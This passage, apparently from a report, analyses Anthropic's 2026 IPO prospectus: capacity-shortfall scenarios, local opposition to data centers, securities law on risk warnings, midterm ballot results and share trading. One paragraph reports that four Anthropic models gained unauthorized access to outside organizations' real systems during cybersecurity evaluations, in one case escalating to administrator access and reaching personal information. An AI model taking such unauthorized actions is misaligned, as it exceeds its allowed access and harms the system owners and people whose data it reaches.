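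- Each dollar of capacity would have brought in $2.08 of revenue, the ratio that Tully gives for the second quarter of 2026, and customers would have bought everything Anthropic could offer.
- The shortage affects research and customer service in their usual proportions.
- Short-term capacity costs 50% more than the late capacity would have. Anthropic says only that it costs significantly more, so this figure is a guess.
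- Other costs stay the same, and Anthropic never recovers the lost sales.

If Anthropic doesn't replace capacity that suppliers fail to deliver, it loses $7.3 billion in revenue. If it doesn't have to pay for that capacity, it saves $3.5 billion, which leaves it $3.8 billion worse off and still owing $66.5 billion for the year. If it still has to pay, for example because it has leased chips for an unfinished building, it owes the full $70 billion and is $7.3 billion worse off.

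If Anthropic can rent all the missing capacity elsewhere, it keeps its revenue but pays $5.25 billion in rent. That leaves it about $1.8 billion worse off if it doesn't have to pay for the late capacity, and about $5.3 billion worse off if it does.

| Missing capacity replaced | Loss if Anthropic does not pay for late capacity | Loss if it does |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.8 billion | $7.3 billion |
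| Half | $2.8 billion | $6.3 billion |
| All | $1.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

In this example, payment terms affect the loss more than the supply of short-term capacity does. Having to pay for the late capacity always adds $3.5 billion to the loss, while replacing all of it saves only $2 billion. Renting short-term capacity would still be worthwhile at up to about twice the normal price.

The revenue assumption is probably too high. At $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of capacity, $70 billion of capacity would bring in about $146 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's third-quarter pace. At $1.50, the lost revenue would be $5.3 billion. Anthropic could also protect its sales by taking capacity from research, which used far more computing than customers did in the first half of 2026. It would then lose less money at first but might have weaker models to sell later.

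The company could afford any of these losses. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before any IPO proceeds. A wider slowdown would be more dangerous because many AI companies would be looking for short-term capacity at once. The price could rise well beyond the assumed 50%, and there might not be enough capacity to rent.

### Local government and Washington

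Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, told Fortune that state and local officials threaten data center expansion more immediately than Washington does, through "moratoriums, environmental reviews, and bottlenecks" in connecting sites to the grid. Tiarsmith, writing for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., applied this to Anthropic, arguing that few companies need new data centers more.

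Pearce's argument is plausible because a town council can stop a project with one vote, while a federal law may take years to pass. But he was assessing the whole industry, and the federal government can harm Anthropic in particular, as it did when it told agencies to stop using Claude. One council controls only the sites within its borders, so local government threatens Anthropic most when many places act together or a state stops issuing permits.

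Rolfes supports part of this view. He ranked compute and energy as the biggest hurdles for Anthropic, ahead of regulation. But he listed local opposition alongside slow grid connections and construction problems, and didn't say which was worst. He also thought Anthropic had "some cushion, but not unlimited cushion" compared with a smaller AI company, because it rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others.

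Developers can build elsewhere, which is one reason to expect less damage. Anthropic has software that distributes its work among different chips and cloud providers, so it does not need a data center in any particular town. Developers also continue to invest in places where opposition is growing. Digital Realty, which owns data centers, bought 873 acres in Georgia even as local bans were spreading there, and had 1.2 gigawatts under construction overall. But Data Center Watch counted opposition groups in every state except Hawaii, and the Queensland project in Australia also met resistance. Moving a project may help Anthropic avoid a ban, but a new site needs its own permits and power, which take time.

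Scarce capacity could also let AI companies charge more. Anthropic would benefit if it had already secured capacity at a fixed price and its customers had no cheaper alternative. But it cut its prices in the third quarter while paying more for short-term capacity, so there is little recent evidence of such a benefit. Owners of finished data centers are more likely to gain, because they can raise the rent when supply is short.

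Slower construction would also hold back Anthropic's rivals, including OpenAI, which depends on partners to build quickly too. Anthropic might therefore lose sales without losing its place in the market. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". In a shortage, they could keep more capacity for their own products, as far as their contracts allow.

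A delay might even save Anthropic money if demand was weaker than expected. Under contracts that require payment only once capacity arrives, the company would owe less while it had fewer customers to serve. It would still have to pay for capacity that suppliers had already delivered under take-or-pay terms.

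## Whether the disclosure was candor or legal routine

Passages quoted by the Associated Press confirm that Anthropic's filing of 26 October warns about both subjects CNBC named in August. Anthropic wrote that data center development "has prompted public controversy and regulatory scrutiny" over the environment, land, water and the sharing of scarce power, and that its business could suffer if regulators responded with new requirements or charges. It also wrote that a serious safety incident involving any company's most advanced AI could trigger "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models had done no harm.

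Anthropic was franker about data centers than about its product. In the first passage, it treats opposition to data centers as a fact. In the second, it makes hostility to AI depend on a future accident, although in the summer's Annenberg survey, more than twice as many Americans expected AI to be bad for the country as expected it to be good.

Commentators disagree about why Anthropic wrote so much about risk. Some see unusual honesty, others the normal caution of lawyers, and others a sales pitch. Some also complain that the filing covers only harm to shareholders. More than one of these readings can be right, because a lawyer may insist on a sentence that is also true and makes the product sound powerful.

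### How other companies word the same risk

A year earlier, in its October 2025 quarterly report, Microsoft, which both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, listed "community opposition, local moratoriums and hyper-local dissent" among the things that may delay its infrastructure. Microsoft was more specific about how opponents act than Anthropic was in its sentence, but described them only as a possible cause of delay. Microsoft has also warned for years that its brand could suffer if its AI products prove controversial because of their effects on privacy, employment or other social issues.

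Nvidia, whose chips are used in many data centers, wrote in November 2025 that a shortage of data centers, energy or capital could reduce its future revenue. It attributed the difficulty of adding energy capacity to regulation, technology and construction, not to opposition from residents. SpaceX also appears, from coverage of its prospectus, to have treated opposition as a legal matter at particular sites.

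Anthropic's wording is the most direct of these, since only Anthropic said that the controversy had already begun. But Anthropic was also the last to write. When Microsoft filed, voters had recently been evenly split on a local data center and no state had stopped issuing permits. By October 2026, a company that wrote only that controversy "may" arise would have looked evasive, so saying it already had took less courage than it would have a year earlier.

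### The argument that Anthropic was frank

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. The passages about Anthropic's own failures support this best. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also admitted that it had underestimated its need for computing capacity.

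The prospectus describes an actual break-in, which gives competitors and opponents something to quote. A company that wanted only to protect itself could have written that its models might behave unexpectedly.

The prospectus's sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is less frank than it first appears. As quoted in DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), it begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes those concerns to people inside the company, outside researchers, regulators and others. It also applies only to systems without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic's directors therefore told investors that serious people hold this fear, which nobody could dispute, without saying whether they share it themselves. Mowshowitz was criticizing this kind of wording when he complained that the company wanted to claim a great mission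 while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

The State of AI, a little-known website, predicted in September that Anthropic's lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The prediction was about half right. Anthropic names the catastrophe in the filing, but in the passages quoted by the Associated Press it repeatedly describes how an event "could adversely affect our business".

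Anthropic's earlier statements make its motive harder to judge. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after a researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson said it had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks. Nolan also found the warnings unsurprising because the company had made them so often. That consistency suggests sincerity, but it also left Anthropic's lawyers little choice but to include the warnings. A chief executive who has publicly estimated the chance of AI destroying humanity cannot safely sign a prospectus that omits the subject, because a buyer's lawyer would contrast the omission with the estimate.

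Disclosing public hostility is weaker evidence of candor than disclosing the break-ins, because newspaper readers in 2026 already knew that data centers were controversial. Outsiders could not know whether opposition had delayed capacity that Anthropic was counting on, and how much, and the quoted passages do not include that information.

### Long lists and what their length shows

Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The usual explanation is that the list protects the company. 杨 wrote in August, before outsiders could read the prospectus, that companies include risk factors both to meet their duties to investors and for legal protection. The cover of Anthropic's 17 November amendment names lawyers at two outside firms, Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati and Freshfields, as well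 as the company's own.

Anthropic's risk section is unusually long. Mills compared the risk sections of selected technology IPOs and found about 69,800 words in Anthropic's, 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 in that of Meta, which went public in 2012 as Facebook. Anthropic's would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. By the Associated Press's count, risks fill 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, or about 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's.

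Quantinuum is the most useful comparison because few people think quantum computers will end humanity, and voters have not removed council members over them. Its section is still 72% as long as Anthropic's. Most of the length of Anthropic's section therefore probably comes from topics many young technology companies have to explain, such as dependence on a few suppliers, rather than from rogue AI or public anger.

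Length is also a poor measure of honesty. Mowshowitz found that the S-1 repeats much of its content many times and uses a lot of standard wording. A company can hide an important warning among trivial ones, and a section can be long because the company has unusual contracts or share classes. Mills's chart compares a few selected companies over 14 years, so it cannot show what is normal for an IPO in 2026.

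Ritter's point explains why Anthropic had a long list, but it doesn't fully explain what the company put in it. SpaceX was subject to the same rules in the same year and wrote far less. An expert quoted by CBS News said Anthropic's main danger "is not an ordinary technology risk".

Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, viewed the legal routine more favorably. He praised the transparency that US markets demand and told the Associated Press that the rules make companies set out their risks very clearly, so that people understand what they are buying. If he is right, a disclosure can be both routine and candid, because the law exists to produce candor from companies that might not offer it. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how courts treat vague or outdated warnings.

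### How much protection a warning gives

The protection comes mainly from "bespeaks caution", a doctrine US judges developed. Under it, a forecast that turns out wrong does not count as misleading if specific warnings accompanied it. In a well-known 1993 case, *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, buyers of bonds in the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City sued because the prospectus had said the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the same prospectus had explained in detail why the casino might not. The court added that a blanket statement that an investment is risky is ordinarily not enough, and that warnings must be tailored to the forecast in dispute.

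Suppose Anthropic had told investors it expected a certain amount of computing capacity in 2027 and warned that local opposition could delay it. If opposition did delay it, a suit over the forecast would probably fail. The doctrine would not protect Anthropic if it had falsely said that a site already had its permits, because that is a statement about the present.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a stronger protection, a safe harbor for public companies' forecasts. It applies when "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany a forecast, or when the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. But Congress excluded IPOs, where buyers have no record of past public reports to check a company against. Microsoft can use the safe harbor for forecasts in its quarterly reports, while Anthropic had to rely on the judges' doctrine for its prospectus,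 so it had an extra reason to write long and specific warnings regardless of its directors' views on openness.

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors only that privacy problems could occur, and in its next two quarterly reports it told them that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states, ruled in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that investors could sue, because such a warning may lead investors to think the problem has not yet occurred. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case.

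The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. The company argued that the warning was about harm to its business and that it had not yet suffered any. The majority let the case continue. The Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the appeal without deciding the question.

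Other appeals courts have ruled for companies. In *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017), a medical device maker had already dropped a distributor when it warned that losing distributors could reduce its sales. The Third Circuit held that the warning was not misleading, because the risk it described was lower sales, and sales had not yet fallen. In 2015, the Sixth Circuit rejected a claim against the restaurant company Yum Brands on the broader ground that risk warnings are about the future and give investors no information about the present.

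Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, so a case against it might well come before judges who must follow the Alphabet and Facebook rulings. Those were fraud cases, in which investors also have to prove intent or recklessness, but an IPO buyer suing under Section 11 doesn't have to prove either.

### Applying the test to a backlash already under way

Anthropic's statement that data centers have "prompted public controversy and regulatory scrutiny" passes the first part of this test because it clearly describes opposition that has already begun.

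The next part of the warning is easier to attack. Anthropic wrote that its business could suffer if regulators imposed new requirements or charges because of the controversy. New York, Texas and Pennsylvania had already acted by 18 November, when the registration took effect, so a buyer could argue that the warning presented as hypothetical something that had already happened. Anthropic could reply, as Globus did, that the risk it described was damage to its own business, which had not yet occurred. The Facebook ruling makes that reply less reliable in California.

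Anthropic's better defense under Section 11 is that buyers already knew about the measures on data centers. Governors announced those measures publicly, whereas Alphabet and Facebook had information that investors largely lacked. Buyers would struggle to show that they had overlooked a statewide moratorium because a prospectus described it as only a possibility.

This defense would not cover facts known mainly to Anthropic and its partners. According to Tiarsmith's secondhand account, the filing warned that organized opposition *could* target projects linked to the company. If many of the objections to the Western Downs project in Queensland arrived before 18 November, and Anthropic knew about them, opponents had already targeted a linked project and the warning would resemble Alphabet's. Queensland postponed the approval in late November, too late to count. A plaintiff would still have to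 show that the omission was material, which is doubtful when it concerns one unbuilt site and the company has contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The warning about a "public backlash" after a safety incident seems fairly safe from legal challenge. It describes a sudden reaction to a particular event, not the distrust of AI that many Americans already felt. Buyers of the stock would have to show that this distrust was already hurting the company, and there is no sign of that in its sales figures.

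All of this assumes that the October wording is unchanged in the final prospectus. If Anthropic replaced the "if" with an account of what the states had done, it removed the weakest part of the passage.

### Whether risk factors inform investors

Research on other companies offers some evidence that investors learn from risk sections and that not all of them are empty routine. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined annual reports from the first years after the SEC began requiring risk factors in them in 2005. They counted words associated with different kinds of risk, such as lawsuits and taxes, and compared the counts with each company's circumstances. Companies facing more risk wrote more, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. The text also helped explain how volatile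 their shares were and how the market valued them.

Specific details seem to matter more than length. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu used software to measure what share of the words in the risk factors of annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011 were names, places, dates or amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific sections, and analysts were better at judging those companies' risks. The sentence about data centers that the Associated Press quotes contains no place, date or amount, so it would score zero on their measure.

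Neither study covers IPOs, where investors know less about the company. *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2010) examined about 2,000 American IPOs from 1996 to 2005. It separated wording that resembled other recent prospectuses, or those of companies in the same industry, from wording particular to each company. Prospectuses with more company-specific wording tended to have offer prices closer to what the market would pay, and so smaller price jumps when trading began, while more standard wording was associated with larger jumps. The study covered whole prospectuses, so it cannot isolate the effect of the risk factors.

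The same two economists tested the legal motive in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (2012). They compared successive versions of each prospectus and found that companies that disclosed more as the sale approached were less likely to be sued, so fuller disclosure appears to protect companies in practice as well as in theory.

These are correlations, and careful companies may both write better prospectuses and set more accurate prices. Anthropic's offering was far larger than almost any in these samples, and professional investors had months of private meetings to ask about data centers, so a general sentence in October probably added little for them. It was more useful to small buyers, who had no such meetings, though few of them are likely to have read 69,800 words to find it.

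### Harm to people who own no shares

Chakravorti agrees that Anthropic warned its investors with "unusual zeal". But he objects that prospectuses developed after the railway manias of the nineteenth century to tell investors what could go wrong for them, not for anyone else.

The passage on data centers illustrates his point. Anthropic reported a controversy over water, land and power, and the possible cost to itself if regulators acted. In the quoted text, it does not say whether the complaints are justified. An investor may not need to know, since even a mistaken protest can delay construction, but it is the main question for a family living beside the site.

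Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam have built a register of 103 AI risks that identifies who was harmed and whether a remedy is available. Its cases include a Polish doctor whose skills eroded through reliance on an algorithm and a Kenyan worker whose job labeling toxic content was traumatic. He argues that his proposed "Public Risk Statement" would also help shareholders, since productivity gains can look larger than they are when nobody counts the cost of checking the AI's work.

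An obvious objection is that Chakravorti wants a securities document to serve a different purpose. Item 105 requires a company to explain risks to itself and its shares, and adding every social harm would make a very long section longer. He avoids part of this objection by proposing a separate document. But a voluntary list of harms to outsiders would give opposing lawyers more to use in court, which is why such statements tend to become vague.

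Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't give the public a right to disclosure. Delaware requires the company to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, and in a listed company they must together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Someone whose electricity bill rises because of a data center can't sue to enforce that duty unless they meet the stockholder requirement. Chakravorti's criticism is therefore stronger against the law than against Anthropic, though the company could still choose to publish more than the law requires.

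### Warnings as advertising

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping its products as so good that they're bad. A warning that a product might take over the world implies that it can do almost anything a customer needs. Critics repeated the charge in June, when, days after submitting its confidential draft, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed and someone could enforce it.

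Investors gave critics some evidence for this. When Anthropic insiders spoke in September of AI destroying humanity, many investors were unconcerned, and Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) called the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish" for AI companies in the short term. The prospectus also describes AI's ability to improve AI as both a danger and an advantage. Anthropic warns that models that help with its research could improve faster than it can evaluate them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that having AI improve AI is its core plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. DMNews reported that Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accused AI company leaders of warning about this in public while boasting to prospective investors that it was their "competitive advantage".

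The advertising theory doesn't easily explain why Amodei signed a public statement in 2023, more than three years before the IPO, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The State of AI accepted that "doom talk has been good for Anthropic", but argued that the specifics of September's resignation didn't fit the suspicion that it was a stunt. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic played down the danger in the prospectus, which it would have had reason to emphasize if it wanted to advertise frightening power.

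The theory explains the passages on public hostility even less well. A town's refusal to host a data center doesn't make anyone more likely to buy Claude, and investors who read about scarce power and angry residents have a reason to expect slower growth. The legal need to disclose a visible risk best explains these warnings, though Anthropic deserves some credit for describing the hostility as something that has already happened.

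Repeated warnings could also make the hostility worse. Fortune's (2026) article on how fears of an AI apocalypse spread describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A warning in a prospectus reaches people through headlines that leave out its conditions. DMNews notes that opponents of advanced AI already treat Anthropic's sentence about humanity as a confession, although Anthropic wrote only that people inside and outside the company had raised the concern.

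## The elections, the share sale and trading since

Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, shortly after Anthropic's public filing. On 18 November, within four weeks of the filing, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the top of the price range it had expected. The two results are compatible, since investors may have expected the company to grow despite the opposition, and might have paid even more without it.

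### Local ballot measures

The ballot measures are the best evidence about data centers from the elections, because most of them dealt with little else. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a count for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

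| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
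| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezoning or permission for a data center | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
| Review requirement | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force, and 21 were in Ohio. The margins were often wide. Conserve Ohio, a local group, supported charter amendments against very large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). In Sunbury, Pataskala, Granville and several other places, more than 70% of voters were in favor.

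In *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, an article for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) put the combined result at 77% for restrictions, out of 265,967 votes. They counted 47 measures, Ballotpedia's 41 plus six held earlier in the year, and some results were still incomplete. The 77% is close to the 75% of voters who told Heatmap's pollsters in August that they opposed a data center nearby. But the average measure drew fewer than 6,000 votes, and such questions tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. The result therefore shows that people act on what they tell pollsters, but it can't be used to estimate national opinion.

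Each measure covers only one town or county, so a developer can still look elsewhere. But some of the milder rules would apply to any data center built for a company like Anthropic. In Grove City, Bonatesta reports, residents must now vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, needs more than half a million gallons of water a day, or draws more than 20 megawatts. The project planned for Anthropic in Queensland would need 72 times that much power. Janesville's rule applies to one site, and only if the project costs more than $450 million, a fraction of what a large AI data center costs.

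More votes were due in December. Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, were to decide whether to authorize bonds for two data centers, and residents of Mandan, North Dakota, were to decide whether to ban data centers.

### Races for office

The effect of data centers on the races for office is harder to judge. Democrats took control of Congress and won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press article, says data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. But the advertising tracker AdImpact found that campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one.

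Democrats often presented data centers as one cause of high living costs, so a vote against higher electricity bills could also be a vote against data centers. Ruddock warns that a statewide victory rarely depends on a single issue, and lists grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement among voters' other concerns. Democrats gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, by Bonatesta's count on 5 November. In a swing that large, many of their candidates would probably have won without mentioning data centers.

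In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had stopped data center approvals in August, pending an audit, but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Voters may have thought Abbott had done too little, or they may have been voting on something else. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected as the state's agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that a pledge to fight data centers had been critical to the victory. Tucker said ranchers everywhere were worried about their water. Winning candidates are not neutral judges of why they won, but Tucker's explanation fits the polls, in which water was an important concern.

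The race for governor of Wisconsin is better evidence that politicians considered the issue important. The Democrat, David Crowley, at first opposed any moratorium, then supported one under pressure from a Republican opponent who wanted him to take a harder line. Crowley also promised to abolish the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and he won. Both candidates evidently thought being tougher on data centers would win votes, although Republicans in Congress are generally friendlier to data centers than Democrats are.

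In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, after running ads that called the senator "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom Brown's ads accused of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had sponsored a bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed to pass. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were "AI boosters" on its own scorecard. Many Republicans who kept their seats may also be boosters, so this does not show that the 13 lost because they supported AI. A better test would compare boosters with skeptics of the same party in equally close districts.

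### Anthropic's side in the campaign

Anthropic also took part in these elections. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which is separate from the polling consultancy of the same name, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

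Neither network got much for its money. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Graham. In a Democratic primary for the House in June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't reject the cause Anthropic was backing. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

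Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The results were mixed for Anthropic. A Congress that wants to regulate AI is closer to the company's own position and may be less willing to help the administration punish it. But many of the same winners want to restrict the data centers Anthropic needs, and a law on AI safety would leave those restrictions in place.

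### What the new governors may do

Governors will probably affect Anthropic's supply of computing capacity more than the local measures will. The Associated Press had called 34 races for governor by 6 November. According to Data Center Watch, 32 of the winners supported stronger regulation of data centers or restrictions on them, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause construction in Georgia, which has been one of the busiest states for new data centers. Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause, seven months after Janet Mills vetoed one.

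Campaign promises of this kind are easier to carry out than most. The governors of New York and Texas had halted approvals by executive action in the summer. Where a new law is needed, Democrats now have full control of the state government in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. However, regulation can mean much less than a ban. Crowley told the Associated Press after the election that the options under discussion included disclosure of water and energy use, proof of local support, and protection for other electricity customers.

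Democrats also won a majority on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which oversees electric utilities, for the first time since 1996. Utility commissions influence how the cost of new power plants and lines is divided among customers, so they can make a data center more expensive without any dispute over a building permit.

President Trump could block federal restrictions. In August he wrote that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should refuse data centers. But a president has less control over state permits and electricity rates, and the industry has begun to adjust. Two days after the vote, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities around its data centers and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, expected the winning candidates to want to keep their promises and warned that towns could lose tax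 revenue as a result.

A week before the elections, Bonifacic predicted that Anthropic's political problem would get worse before it got better. That prediction now looks right about data centers, although the company was already committed to buying most of its capacity before the winners could take office.

### The road show and the price

Anthropic began its road show on 10 November, a week after the vote. In the video for investors, Amodei said that if AI companies "do this right", they could create "an age of miracles" and solve problems that have defeated humanity for millennia, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully while running a viable business. These remarks concern the dangers of AI, not the public's hostility to it or to data centers. His talk of miracles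 is also in tension with his argument in August that most people had stopped believing grand promises about AI and that only results would win back their trust.

Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. Its original offer was 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. It instead sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion, a third more. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026) attributed the price to strong demand for Claude and Claude Code, the company's programming tool. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that up to 20% of the shares, or about $16 billion worth, were set aside for small investors.

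CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms the $81.3 billion and compares it with $75 billion for SpaceX in June. Both figures exclude the extra shares that the underwriters could buy, but Anthropic also holds the record with those included. According to Anthropic's pricing notice, existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, for about $2 billion. Anthropic received the rest of the money, plus the $12.2 billion for the extra shares, before the underwriters' fees.

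Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, valued the company at $1.5 trillion when the shares were priced. A day later, Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave the lower figure of $1.3 trillion, even though the share price had risen. This is probably because the $1.5 trillion is fully diluted, meaning that it also counts shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees. At the first day's closing price, the same number of shares would be worth almost $1.8 trillion.

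### The first day of trading

The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offering price, and fell to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price. American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 2.3%.

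Investors who bought in the offering gained $14.17 a share by the close, or about $13.9 billion on 980 million shares. Including the underwriters' extra shares, the gain was about $16 billion. Anthropic could have raised roughly that much more by selling the same shares at the closing price. Anyone who bought at the opening price lost 13% by the end of the day. The offering investors' gain is weak evidence about the backlash, because the price could rise without any overnight change involving data centers. The banks may have set the offering price low enough to be sure of selling a very large number of shares in a falling market.

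Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI would turn out with little attention to safety and how it would turn out if people were "obsessed with safety", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). His remark bears on the risk in the prospectus that a serious accident could cause a public backlash, and it gives the public a demanding standard for judging Anthropic if one of its own models causes such an accident.

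Donations may do more than speeches to change Anthropic's image. The seven co-founders say they plan to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company is putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Inquisitr, citing TechCrunch, reported that the fund, staff pledges and company matches could provide a total of $156 billion for philanthropy. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that AI could concentrate wealth and erode trust, and giving on this scale is a more substantial response than the health care plan it described to investors in August. However, the amount depends on the share price, and the donations don't in themselves help people who object to a data center's noise or water use.

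### Whether investors discounted the backlash

In August, Wealth Professional reported that Anthropic might be worth about $2 trillion when it went public. Expectations had fallen to about $1.5 trillion before the October filing, and the shares were priced at about that level. Opposition to data centers was rising in the same months, and investors asked executives about it, but the valuation does not by itself show how much the backlash worried investors.

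Measuring from May suggests the opposite. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion that month, and its value rose by more than half over the next six months, while states began to halt approvals and voters organized against data centers. The backlash did not cause that rise. Investors were paying for Anthropic's very fast revenue growth, which could have hidden a large discount for political risk.

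The August figure is also a poor baseline because it was only a forecast of what investors might pay. Several other things had changed by November. Shares of data center companies fell sharply in October. On 2 November, the day before the elections, Anthropic published results showing slower growth and an operating loss. ABC News reported that the Nasdaq was 11% below an earlier high by 5 November. *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (Katz, 2026) describes growing worry that investors had overpaid for AI companies in general.

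The fall in data center shares is inconclusive because it has at least two plausible explanations. Investors may have expected towns and states to block new projects, or they may have expected AI companies to need fewer data centers. Either would reduce a developer's future income.

A simple formula shows why the price alone can't separate such causes. If a company's payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate, its value is

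value = next year's payments ÷ (required return − growth rate)

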